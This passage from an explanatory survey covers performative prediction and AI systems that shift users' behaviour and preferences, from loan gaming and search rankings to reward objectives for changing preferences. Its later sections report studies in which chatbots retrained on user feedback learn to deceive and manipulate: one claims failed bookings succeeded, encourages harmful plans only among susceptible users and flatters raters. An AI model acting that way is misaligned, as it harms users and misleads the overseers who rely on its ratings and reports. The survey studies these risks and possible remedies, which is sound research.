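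The experiment tested payments of about $3 a week, and people may put more effort into changing their behaviour to get a loan. When they enrolled, participants discussed how to change each kind of behaviour, which the researchers intended as a substitute for what borrowers would learn over time. The study has since appeared under two other titles, *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation* (2023) and *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2026). The figures here are from the 2020 version.

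A deployer may be able to predict some of these responses without an experiment. Björkegren and colleagues asked 177 people, including academics, research assistants and online workers, how Kenyans would respond to each incentive. Their answers implied how hard each behaviour would be to manipulate, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.75 with the measured difficulty, although the respondents thought gaming would be easier than it was.

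Outside experiments, gaming can be large when the stakes are high. The same paper cites research from Colombia, where local officials learned the formula used to decide who could receive social benefits. The manipulation that followed amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

### Moving a search result down one place

In 2017, the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and put boxes with its own products in prominent places. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues set out to measure how many clicks such changes redirect. This measurement gives a lower bound on a firm's performative power, which is the most the firm could change people's data.

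Researchers had no access to Google's algorithm, so they used a browser extension to change the results page users saw. The extension hid each page as it loaded, picked an arrangement at random, and showed the page about 40 milliseconds later. Some arrangements swapped two results, and others hid advertisements or shopping boxes. Repeating a search brought back the same arrangement, so users had no obvious sign that anything had changed. The experiment ran for five months with 85 people and recorded 56,971 clicks, almost all on Google.

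The top result received 43% of clicks in its usual place and 24% when it appeared second. Moving it to third place lowered its share by 27 percentage points. On pages with a shopping box, adding the box and any advertisements while moving the result down one place reduced its clicks by 66%. Such pages made up only 3.2% of the data.

Performative power for this outcome is therefore at least 0.27. Hardt and colleagues had earlier derived a much smaller bound, 0.0048, from a study of search advertisements by Narayanan and Kalyanam. Few people click on any given advertisement, so even a large relative effect is small in absolute terms. The relative effect was also smaller for advertisements, where the first slot drew 21% more clicks than the second. On Google, the same result drew 79% more clicks in first place than in second.

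The 85 participants were people the researchers trusted and had contacted personally or by email, so they may not represent search users in general, but the Commission had reported an effect of similar size in the United Kingdom for a move of two places.

The design also can't measure slow responses, because it randomizes each search separately and assumes that an altered page doesn't affect what the user does on later searches. If Google demoted good results permanently, for example, users might learn to scroll further or go elsewhere. The researchers kept their changes small to make the assumption plausible. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, ended after a week because the changes made the results noticeably worse.

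Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. An engine that ranked these results by raw clicks would therefore have left any of the tested orders in place, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe all of them as close to performatively stable. This is some of the best field evidence that a stable model need not be a good one. Google's usual top result got more clicks in first place than the second or third result did when moved there, which suggests that the usual order was better than the alternatives. Nobody could have learned this from clicks on one order alone. But engines can correct click data for position, so a real ranking system may be less prone to this error than one that counts raw clicks.

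### Warnings in schools

The Wisconsin dropout system used more than 40 facts about each student. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the state maintained that the system's predictions could lead to help that keeps students in school. The comparison of students on either side of a cut-off, described earlier, estimated a 5% effect on graduation, with a confidence interval that included zero.

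*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites more encouraging work by Faria and colleagues (2017), whose experiments suggested that early-warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. This is compatible with the Wisconsin finding, because the two methods measure different effects. An experiment that gives some schools a warning system measures the system's whole effect, including any new attention to students at risk, whereas the Wisconsin comparison measures only the effect of the high-risk label on students near the cut-off, in schools that already have the system.

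The label's effect matters more for retraining, because a retrained model mostly changes which students get which label. If the label raises the chance of graduating by 5 percentage points and a new model gives it to an extra 2% of students, the state's graduation rate would rise by 0.1 points. Even if the effect were 12 points, the top of the confidence interval, the rate would rise by only 0.24 points. If the label has about the same effect on other students, retraining this system would barely change its own data.

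### Opinions after writing or talking with an AI

Assistants built on language models can change what people think as well as what they click on. In a 2023 randomized experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, writing with a language model that favoured a particular opinion shifted people's views on policy issues. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites this and other results.

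In 2025, Salvi and colleagues reported on debates between people and OpenAI's GPT-4. Leaving ties aside, GPT-4 was more persuasive than humans 64.4% of the time when it had basic demographic information, which is odds of about 1.8 to 1 in its favour. This rate doesn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved.

Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for example from 80 to 64 on a 100-point scale. The effect lasted at least two months. If a developer collects new feedback every month to retrain a model, some of it will therefore come from people whose opinions the previous model changed, as in the models with memory in the last section.

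In these studies, researchers gave the AI a position to favour or a belief to argue against. The results are therefore closer to performative power than to the effect of everyday use. They show that an assistant can move opinions when someone sets it up to do so. An assistant used for recipes and spreadsheets may move opinions much less each time, but people use it far more often.

The effect of everyday use also depends on how much people rely on what they are told. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) notes that most studies of AI advice record what people intend or report, and few observe them acting on it. In experiments on other automated advice, people sometimes follow advice more closely when they think it comes from an algorithm, but they sometimes reject an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

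### AI-favoured words in human speech

Language models use some words more often than people do. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite several studies, published between 2024 and 2026, that found these words spreading in academic writing and in podcasts. Academic authors may have pasted in a model's text or had a model edit their own. Speech is better evidence that people's own word choice has changed, because a podcast guest who uses one of these words has probably picked it up from somewhere, although some podcasters read from scripts that a model helped write.

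The size of language models' effect on how people speak is hard to measure because there is no good control group. A person who never uses a language model still reads articles and hears podcasts by people who do. If AI-favoured words spread from one person to another, comparing users with non-users will underestimate the total effect. Comparing speech before and after the release of a popular model avoids this problem, but a word that was already becoming fashionable then looks like an effect of the model.

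Shared use of a model can also make people's work more alike. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite controlled studies in which AI help improved the quality or novelty of individual work but reduced the variety across people. Keeping old text slows the loss of variety in training data, but it doesn't address their concern that newly written human text may already reflect what its author has read and heard from models. A developer who pays for fresh human writing therefore can't be sure that no model has influenced it.

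### Detecting influence in a data stream

When no group can be kept unaffected by the model, a deployer can vary its predictions over time instead of across people. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to determine whether a model is causing the drift in a data stream. Ordinary drift detectors detect changes in the data but don't identify their cause.

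Their method replaces the model's predictions with a fixed pattern for a while. It works in three stages:

1. Divide cases into groups by one feature. Predict 1 for some groups and 0 for the others, whatever the model would have said, and swap the predictions at regular intervals.
2. In each interval, compare the first cases with the last ones to see which kinds have become more common.
3. Test whether these changes differ between cases that the pattern labelled correctly and cases that it labelled wrongly.

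Suppose a lender approves all small loans and refuses all large ones for 1,000 applications, then does the reverse for the next 1,000. If approvals attract similar applications, applications for small loans will become more common in the first interval and less common in the second. A recession might also change the mix of applications, but its effect is unlikely to reverse every time the lender switches rules.

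On artificial data, the method found strong feedback loops in almost every run but often missed weak ones. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs, despite a nominal threshold of 1%. In tests on three real datasets with artificial feedback added, detection was nearly perfect on data about loans and drinking water unless the feedback was very weak. It failed on credit card data in which only 0.172% of cases belonged to the rarer class.

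A standard detector that monitors error for increases missed the drift in the same artificial streams, because self-fulfilling predictions don't raise a model's error and can lower it. The mortality model described at the start has the same problem. Another standard detector, which monitors the features, found the drift when a suitable model was running and did better than the new method at most of the strengths tested, but it can't identify where the drift came from.

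The new method has to run before the model reaches a stable state. After that, the data stop changing, so there is no drift to detect, even though a different model would produce different data. The method also requires the deployer to make wrong predictions on purpose. A video platform might accept that for a small share of its visitors, but a hospital could not withhold treatment to see whether its mortality model was self-fulfilling. Gower-Winter and colleagues found no real dataset with known performative drift on which to test the method.

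### From measured effects to ε

Because ε has to cover every pair of models the deployer might choose, a measurement that compares two of them, θ and θ', gives only a lower bound:

ε ≥ (distance between D(θ) and D(θ')) / (distance between θ and θ').

To guarantee that retraining converges, a deployer needs an upper bound on how much a change of model can shift the data. A change between two untested models could always shift the data more than the changes already tested. A finding of no effect therefore can't show that retraining will converge, unless there is other reason to think the response is equally weak for other models.

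The Kenyan experiment comes closest to measuring ε, because it varied the parameters of a rule directly. A one-cent change in the payment for texts changed the average number of texts by 24.5, so ε is at least 24.5 in those units. The same change in the payment for people called during working hours changed the number of people called by 0.5. Because ε must cover every possible change to the rule, the behaviour that is easiest to fake determines it. Whether 24.5 is large depends on the loss function, because convergence depends on εβ/γ.

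Even a large ε may do little harm if everyone responds to a rule in the same way. If everyone sends exactly 11 fewer texts, for example, a lender that refits its rule for predicting income by least squares will get the same slope on texts and a different intercept, and further retraining will change nothing. Retraining works less well when some people send 20 fewer texts and others don't change how many they send, because the number of texts then reflects willingness to game as well as income. The spread in gaming ability that Björkegren and colleagues found may therefore matter more than the average response.

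Other measurements are harder to convert into an effect per unit change in model parameters. An experiment can swap two search results, but the distance in parameters between ranking models that would produce the two orderings is unknown. Persuasion experiments compare an AI with a human debater or with no conversation, so they don't show how opinions would change if a developer modified the assistant slightly, which is the effect that matters for retraining.

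Most of these studies also measured only one response to one system, over a week or a single search. To see whether changes shrink from round to round, a deployer needs at least three successive models, as in Hardt's method for calculating b from three forecasts, and a held-out group to remove the effect of outside changes. None of the studies above retrained a model on the data it had changed and then measured the response again. Björkegren and colleagues examined periodic retraining, which they describe as the usual approach in industry, but only in simulation, where it could converge slowly or not at all. For language models, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno write that the full loop, in which people's AI-influenced work trains the next model, remains unstudied.

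## AI systems that change what their users want

In earlier sections, a deployed model changed the data but not the standard for judging the model. A bank's model may affect how many borrowers default, but the bank counts a default as a loss either way. When a system is judged by its users' own opinions of it, the system can change that standard too by changing their opinions.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that request and order fast food. If the assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than reminding her to eat well, the assistant may have helped change her mind. Alice is now satisfied,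 but she might have been horrified by this outcome when she made her first request.

One way to handle this is to treat Alice's satisfaction as an outcome in the data. Performative risk would then be her average dissatisfaction, judged by what she wants at the time, and the performatively optimal assistant would be the one that keeps her most satisfied, however her wants have changed. But this definition favours her later wants over her earlier ones without justification.

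### A decision process with changing preferences

Carroll and colleagues make the choice explicit by extending the standard model of reinforcement learning. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- a set of states s of the outside world
- a set of preference states ψ, which cover anything that affects a person's judgement, including beliefs and moods
- a set of actions a open to the system
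- a transition rule T(s', ψ' | s, ψ, a), which gives the chance of each next state and next preference state
- a reward function R_ψ(s, a, s') for each preference state.

A person in any preference state can judge any action, including actions the system takes when she is in a different state. For example, a sober person can have firm views about what her friends should let her do when she is drunk. If no policy is best by the standards of every preference state the person could reach, the process is "normatively ambiguous".

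In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original preferences. The rewards per step are:

| | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| By Bob's original preferences | 10 | −100 |
| By his changed preferences | −100 | 100 |

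Suppose the system maximizes real-time reward, which scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step:

U_RT = sum over t of R_{ψ_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The first conspiracy theory gives a reward of −100 because Bob still has his original preferences, but each later one gives 100. Over H steps, the total is 100(H − 1) − 100, compared with 10H for doing nothing, so influencing Bob is the better policy whenever H is 3 or more. Over ten steps, the total is 800 instead of 100, although it would be −1,000 under Bob's original preferences.

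Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning to maximize total engagement have roughly this objective, because each click reflects what the viewer wants at that moment.

A defender of real-time reward could reply that if Bob really minded, his original score for the first step should be lower. Over ten steps, any score below −800 would make influence a losing policy. But the changed Bob could then raise his scores to make influence worthwhile again, the original Bob could lower his further, and this could continue forever. Adding up the rewards assumes that the two Bobs use the same scale, and it isn't clear how anyone could check that.

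Carroll and colleagues also give a more benign version of the example, in which an AI trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her phone. She dislikes nudges when she is tired, but once she has energy she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. The rewards and transitions are the same as Bob's. Many people would side with Bob's original preferences and Diana's changed ones, but a formula that uses only the rewards and transitions gives the same answer in both cases.

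### Scoring by initial preferences

A developer could instead score every step by the preferences the user had at the start, ψ₀. This is roughly what happens if the developer learns a reward model from a user's early ratings and then trains the system to maximize it. Later changes in the user's preferences don't affect the score, so the system seems to have no incentive to cause them.

This works if Bob starts with his original preferences, because the system then does nothing. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learns the reward model, every conspiracy theory the system shows him scores 100, even if he later loses interest. The highest-scoring policy is then to keep showing them to him and draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

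Retraining the reward model may not help. Suppose there is a 5% chance on any given day that Bob has lost interest despite the system's efforts. If the developer asks him for new ratings on a random day, there is a 95% chance that he will still be a conspiracy theorist, in which case the new reward model will match the old one. On average, it would take 20 retrainings to find him on a day when he has lost interest. The system would then leave him alone, and he would keep his original preferences. Retraining therefore reproduces whichever preferences the system has been maintaining, much as it reproduces a performatively stable model.

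Scoring by initial preferences can also push people away from those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that scores by this ambition will encourage him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it, and by his new preferences each step is worth −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him because only his old ambition counts. Carroll and colleagues note that, under this scoring, the best policy stays the same however unhappy he becomes.

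### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for such a process. The third column below shows what a system with each objective would do if Bob starts with his original preferences and the horizon, the number of steps the system plans for, is at least three.

| Objective | Whose preferences count | Effect on Bob | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Influences him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
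| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every step | Influences him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock preferences in, or leave the person unhappy later |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Can't aim for better preferences than these, and still makes Derek a poet |
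| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the system must not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Rules out good influence and often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Still allows clickbait, and prevents useful planning |
| Privileged reward | Those of one preference state chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose, and the system may still change the person |
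| ParetoUD | Those of every preference state the person could reach | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

Final reward favours influence even more than real-time reward does. With a single step, doing nothing scores 10 under Bob's original preferences, which he keeps, while influencing him scores 100 under his changed preferences. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training language models on human ratings, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters the rater or hides a problem can get a higher rating.

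ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues propose, accepts only policies that every preference state rates at least as highly as doing nothing:

expected total of R_ψ under π ≥ expected total of R_ψ under inaction, for every ψ.

It picks one of these policies that can't be improved for one preference state without making it worse for another. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Bob's original preferences give inaction the highest possible score, so showing him any conspiracy theory would fail the test. Diana's nudges fail too, because her example has the same numbers.

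Requiring a result to be acceptable under every set of preferences isn't a complete safeguard either. In another example, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two. An AI system can make him more anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. This passes the ParetoUD test because the result is at least as good as inaction under each set of preferences. But Charlie now worries more and misses a higher target, so he rates his days at −5 instead of −1. ParetoUD doesn't detect this because it compares outcomes only within each set of preferences, not how Charlie feels before and after the change.

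### Why changing the horizon doesn't remove the incentive

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximizes it changes the course of a person's preferences, compared with the system doing nothing:

P(ψ₀, …, ψ_{H−1} | π*) ≠ P(ψ₀, …, ψ_{H−1} | inaction) for every optimal policy π*.

Long horizons create such incentives because a lasting gain eventually outweighs a one-time loss. Suppose changing a person loses the system C in reward overall but adds g at every step. Over a horizon of H steps, the change increases total reward if gH is greater than C. For Bob, g is 90 and C is 200, so it takes three steps, as found above. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for real-time reward, in which a person has two possible preference states and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the second state allows a higher average reward than the system could earn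 without changing the person, influencing the person is optimal over a long enough horizon.

A short planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps to carry out or to produce a reward, but it can encourage influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click now but makes the viewer trust later recommendations less. A recommender that plans only for the next click will choose it, while one with a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. But a longer horizon could also give a recommender an incentive to encourage addictive viewing, which it could not plan if it considered only the next click.

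The best horizon may also be shorter or longer than a range of harmful ones. In one of their constructed examples, doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influencing the user loses 10 at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually falling below zero. Influence earns more in total than doing nothing only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Shortening the horizon from 20 steps to 10 to discourage influence would therefore create an incentive for it.

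### When short-sighted training rewards later effects

A system may also pursue long-term effects even though its developer rewards only immediate ones. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied how this can happen. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm's behaviour causes in its own inputs. They call an incentive to cause such a shift "hidden" if the learner would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited capacity and training.

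In one test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a whole point. Always cooperating therefore earns 0 per round, compared with −0.5 for always defecting, but an agent that maximizes only the current reward should defect. Agents with ordinary short-sighted training defected.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many agents side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate. Each agent's training still counted only the current reward, but the selection step favoured agents that were benefiting from their earlier cooperation. A firm selects in a similar way when it compares recommenders by their results after deployment.

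Some agents cooperated even when selection happened after every round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that this happened because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too, so cooperation is correlated with higher rewards. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, showed a similar effect without any selection step. Even when set to ignore future rewards, it cooperated 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

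Their remedy, context swapping, moves the agents between several copies of the environment, so that when one agent cooperates, a different agent benefits. In these tests it reduced cooperation almost to the level of ordinary training, though as much as 20% remained with small populations and frequent selection.

It worked poorly in a simulated news service designed so that each recommendation raised a user's interest in the recommended topic. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner and changed users' interests more. The extra change appeared only when accuracy was above 60%, so a test on a weak recommender could have missed it.

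### Language models trained on user feedback

Similar problems can arise when a chatbot learns from its users' ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, repeatedly retrained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. Before this retraining, the model had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all cases.

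Within a few rounds of retraining, it learned harmful behaviour in all four settings they tried:

- In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged users who wanted to take drugs, steal or commit violence.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that their booking had succeeded.
- When users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying smoking, it left out the risks.
- In political conversations, it agreed strongly with users' views, however extreme.

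In the first version of the experiment, every simulated user rewarded such behaviour. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% did. The model learned to treat those users differently, encouraging their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions didn't suggest this.

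Even a small group of susceptible users can affect what training rewards. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and a harmful answer gains one point with each of them and loses one with anyone else. Giving harmful answers to everybody would change the average rating by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, so training would discourage it. Giving them only to susceptible users would raise the average by 0.02. If the model can tell the users apart, which personalization also requires, training favours the harmful answers however few susceptible users there are.

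Two safeguards had mixed results. Adding safety examples to the training data had little effect on harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of it, but it improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, this stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

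The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When 2% of users were susceptible, the scores did not differ. General tests can miss the behaviour because they are unlikely to contain the cues that trigger it. Williams and colleagues found that a language model could often recognize the harmful answers in conversations like those used in training, but it was less reliable when the manipulation was subtle.

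No real users took part, so the results show what training can produce if some people give such ratings, but not how many people do. The experiment is better evidence that models exploit users' preferences than that they change them. The users in the therapy example already wanted to do something harmful, and a fixed rule determined how they rated the answers. The smoking example is the only one in which the assistant's advice changed what users did and so affected their later ratings, and the researchers call that setting unrealistic.

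A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, cited by Williams and colleagues the same year, found that training on human feedback can lead a model to mislead human raters about whether its answers to factual and coding questions are correct. Paid raters should be harder to manipulate than users, because a model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer.

The harmful behaviour appeared with horizons of only one or two conversational turns. In exploratory runs of up to ten turns, training was unstable and the behaviour did not become much worse. Williams and colleagues attribute this to the training method and expect better long-horizon methods to make manipulation more effective.

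### Penalizing changes in preferences

A developer could try to predict how a recommender will change its users and penalize those changes before deploying it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated users whose tastes changed as they used the service. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes. A long-horizon recommender pushed most users toward one such set of tastes, and a short-sighted one did the same to a lesser degree.

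The proposed objective adds two terms to ordinary engagement. If r(x, ψ) is the value of item x to a user with preferences ψ, the recommender maximizes the expected total of

r(x_t, ψ_t) + ν₁ r(x_t, ψ₀) + ν₂ r(x_t, ψ_t^random).

The second term judges the chosen item by the user's initial preferences. The third judges it by the preferences the user would have had at that time if the service had shown items at random. The weights ν₁ and ν₂ determine how much these terms matter. The main experiment gave all three terms equal weight, with these results:

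| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by preferences under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.7 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.3 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.9 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.1 |

Users of the unpenalized long-horizon recommender ended up choosing items that had negative value to them by both reference standards. The penalty corrected this but reduced engagement by 30%, which Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call slight, though a commercial platform might disagree. The penalized recommender's high sum is also unsurprising, since it was trained to maximize that sum.

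Because a real platform can't see its users' preferences, the researchers trained a second model to infer them from 7,500 simulated histories of ten choices each, and then used it to train and evaluate recommenders. The model ranked the recommenders correctly but greatly overestimated the unpenalized long-horizon one, giving it a sum of 7.2 when the true sum was 3.4. Its estimate for the penalized one was nearly right, at 15.2 instead of 15.5. In this test, the error was largest for the system that manipulated users most. The method also assumes that the developer knows roughly how people choose items given their preferences.

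### Ignoring reward that comes through changed preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose removing the reward for influence instead of penalizing the change. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it on purpose, as with a person's political beliefs. The system evaluates each action as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. This path-specific objective counts every effect of an action except those that pass through the delicate part.

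In a small example, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path, and the agent could push her into the river. An ordinary agent pushes her. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates its reward as if she stayed on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing her and takes the long path. If she falls in by accident, it takes the short path, because it responds to changes in the delicate state (here, the person's position) even though it has no incentive to cause them.

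For Bob, the default could be doing nothing. The system would then score every conspiracy theory by his original preferences, at −100, and show him none. This approach is close to the natural shifts reward in the table of objectives, and it has the same weakness with Derek. His original preferences favour becoming a poet, so the system would still encourage him, and his preferences would change as a side effect.

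Farquhar and colleagues accept such side effects in principle. They argue that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens under pressure in the right places but not when someone fumbles with it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues define influence incentives more broadly, to include side effects, partly because many real settings don't seem stable.

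The problem appears in Farquhar and colleagues' own test of the method, on a version of Krueger and colleagues' news service. The method slowed but did not stop the change in users' interests, with little loss of accuracy. Users became more interested in whatever they saw, so even random recommendations changed their interests, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeated the same topics. The experiment also suggests why context swapping had done poorly on the news service. Swapping slowed learning at first but eventually made the recommender more accurate, which changed users' interests more.

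### Choosing a baseline

Both remedies need an estimate of what people would have wanted without the system's influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one. The developer can simulate a trusted default policy, assume a rule for how preferences normally change, or hold preferences fixed at their starting point. Simulation needs a good model of the user, an assumed rule may be wrong, and fixed preferences can lead to lock-in.

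Carroll, Dragan and colleagues use random recommendations to approximate having no recommender. But a service that picks videos at random still affects its viewers, and the effect depends on which videos are in its catalogue.

Experiments can't fully establish how AI systems change what their users want. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally can't determine effects along particular causal paths longer than one step unless the developer makes further assumptions. Keeping some new users away from a recommender wouldn't give a baseline free of its influence either, because tastes, like AI-favoured words, can spread from users to non-users. If most people have used a service for years, it may be impossible to find anyone it hasn't influenced.

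Even a good baseline would not settle which changes are harmful. People use tutors and therapists because they want to change, and a penalty on all changes would discourage the ones they came for. A student who is bored by mathematics might come to enjoy it with a good tutor, but a system that scores outcomes by her initial preferences would have little incentive to help her do so. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They usually prefer the first because it leaves room for changes that come from good arguments or evidence.

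A developer can permit some influence by choosing which parts of a person to treat as delicate. In their news experiment, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interests but not their loyalty to the service, since they saw nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good recommendations. The developer of a language tutor could let it affect a student's vocabulary and confidence but protect her political views.

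Such a line is much harder to draw for a general assistant, because people ask it about their diet, politics and religion. A sound argument and a misleading one could change a person's preferences by the same amount, so a penalty based on the size of the change would treat them alike.

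## Shared norms when assistants learn from the people they influence

Bob and Diana were individual users, so a developer unsure about their changed preferences could ask other people for a second opinion. This doesn't work if most people use assistants and their views have shifted in the same way. Intended behaviour also depends on norms that many people share, such as how blunt advice should be or what a boss may ask of staff. Assistants can influence these norms while learning them from people's feedback.

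Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, published a model of this loop in July 2026. It describes pairs of one user and one personal assistant, using three quantities:

- V, the values the user holds now
- M, the assistant's model of those values
- E, the environment, meaning the values that would serve the user best under current social conditions.

Each is a point in a space whose axes are different values, such as privacy or loyalty. E moves as society changes. For example, a wave of fraud might make it wise to share fewer family photos online. A user gradually learns this from experience, but her assistant learned from her older habits and keeps suggesting that she post family photos.

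### A lag that user feedback doesn't reveal

Two equations link the three quantities:

M(t+1) = M(t) + λ[V(t) − M(t)]

V(t+1) = V(t) + α[M(t) − V(t)] + w[E(t) − V(t)]

At each step, the assistant moves its model, M, a share λ of the way towards the user. The user moves a share w of the way towards the environment and a share α of the way towards M. Since M is an average of her past values, the assistant's influence moves her towards what she used to think.

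"Influence strength" is a clearer name for α than "alignment strength", the term Tomašev and colleagues use for how closely the assistant's conversation follows M. In the equations, α only moves the user, and how well M fits her depends on λ. Tomašev and colleagues accept in a footnote that α may be seen as a type of AI influence.

Suppose the environment moves by v at every step, always in the same direction. In the long run the user and the assistant's model move at that speed too, which fixes the distances between them:

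1. The assistant's model moves by λ(V − M) per step. This must equal v, so V − M = v/λ.
2. The user moves by w(E − V) − α(V − M), which must also equal v. So w(E − V) = v + αv/λ.
3. Dividing by w gives the user's lag, E − V = v(α + λ)/(λw).

With λ = 0.1, w = 0.05 and v = 0.002, the equations give these results:

| Influence α | User's lag behind E | Gap between user and assistant | Steps for the user to close 90% of a sudden change |
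|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 45 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 97 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 286 |

The gap between user and assistant doesn't depend on α, so a developer who checks how well assistants match their users would find the same small mismatch in all three rows, even though users in the last row are six times as far behind as those in the first.

Users wouldn't notice much either. In the model, people use an assistant less when it fits them badly, with probability exp(−5 × gap²). At a gap of 0.02 this is 99.8%. People also delegate tasks to the assistant, which acts on M and so lags even further behind than they do. On the paper's utility scale, where 1 is a perfect fit with the environment, the score is 0.99 without influence and 0.87 at α = 0.5.

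The size of the lag depends heavily on the assumption that the environment keeps moving in one direction. If it instead moves at random in steps of the same size, the two equations give typical lags of only 0.006, 0.009 and 0.015. Tomašev and colleagues treat the steady-drift result as a lower bound for random change, but it is one only if the change has a consistent average direction.

### Recovering from a sudden change

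The simulations used 1,000 user-assistant pairs and 60 dimensions of value, 40 common to everyone and 20 local to a community. Users also changed a little at random and moved towards the average of their neighbours in a social network. Over runs of 10,000 steps, utility fell as influence rose.

In one experiment, the environment jumped by 0.8 units, and the researchers counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the influence was stronger, and the times rose sharply when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. The problem is smaller when assistants learn faster. At α = 0.5, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.5 would cut the steady lag in the table from 0.24 to 0.08, though Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating could cause oscillations in practice.

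In a harsher test, the environment moved by 1.5 units at step 30 of 150. The population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while the one with α = 0.5 remained far from the new norms. The paper describes the second population as trapped, but the equations suggest that it was still recovering, but slowly. By the end of the run, 37% of the original distance would remain at α = 0.5, compared with 6% at α = 0.1.

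Tomašev and colleagues also prove that their basic system always settles. Under its two equations, every user would eventually catch up with the environment if it stopped moving. Lock-in is therefore a delay in this model, and its importance depends on how long a step lasts. The model doesn't define that length, so 286 steps could be a year or a lifetime.

The same test shows how influence can make its own effects harder to notice. At α = 0.1, users adapt fast enough to notice that their assistants are out of date, and use would fall to about 70% according to the equations. At α = 0.5, use never falls below about 94%, because users stay close to the assistants' old picture of them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". But in their basic model, a drop in use doesn't reduce α, so even people who stop using an assistant remain under its influence.

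Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear, makes a mismatch harder to notice. The paper represents sycophancy with an index s between 0 and 1, which changes the chance of use to exp(−5(1 − s) × gap²). Sycophancy makes little difference when the gap is 0.02. If the assistant learns very slowly (λ = 0.01), the gap is 0.2, and the chance of use is 82% with s = 0 and 98% with s = 0.9.

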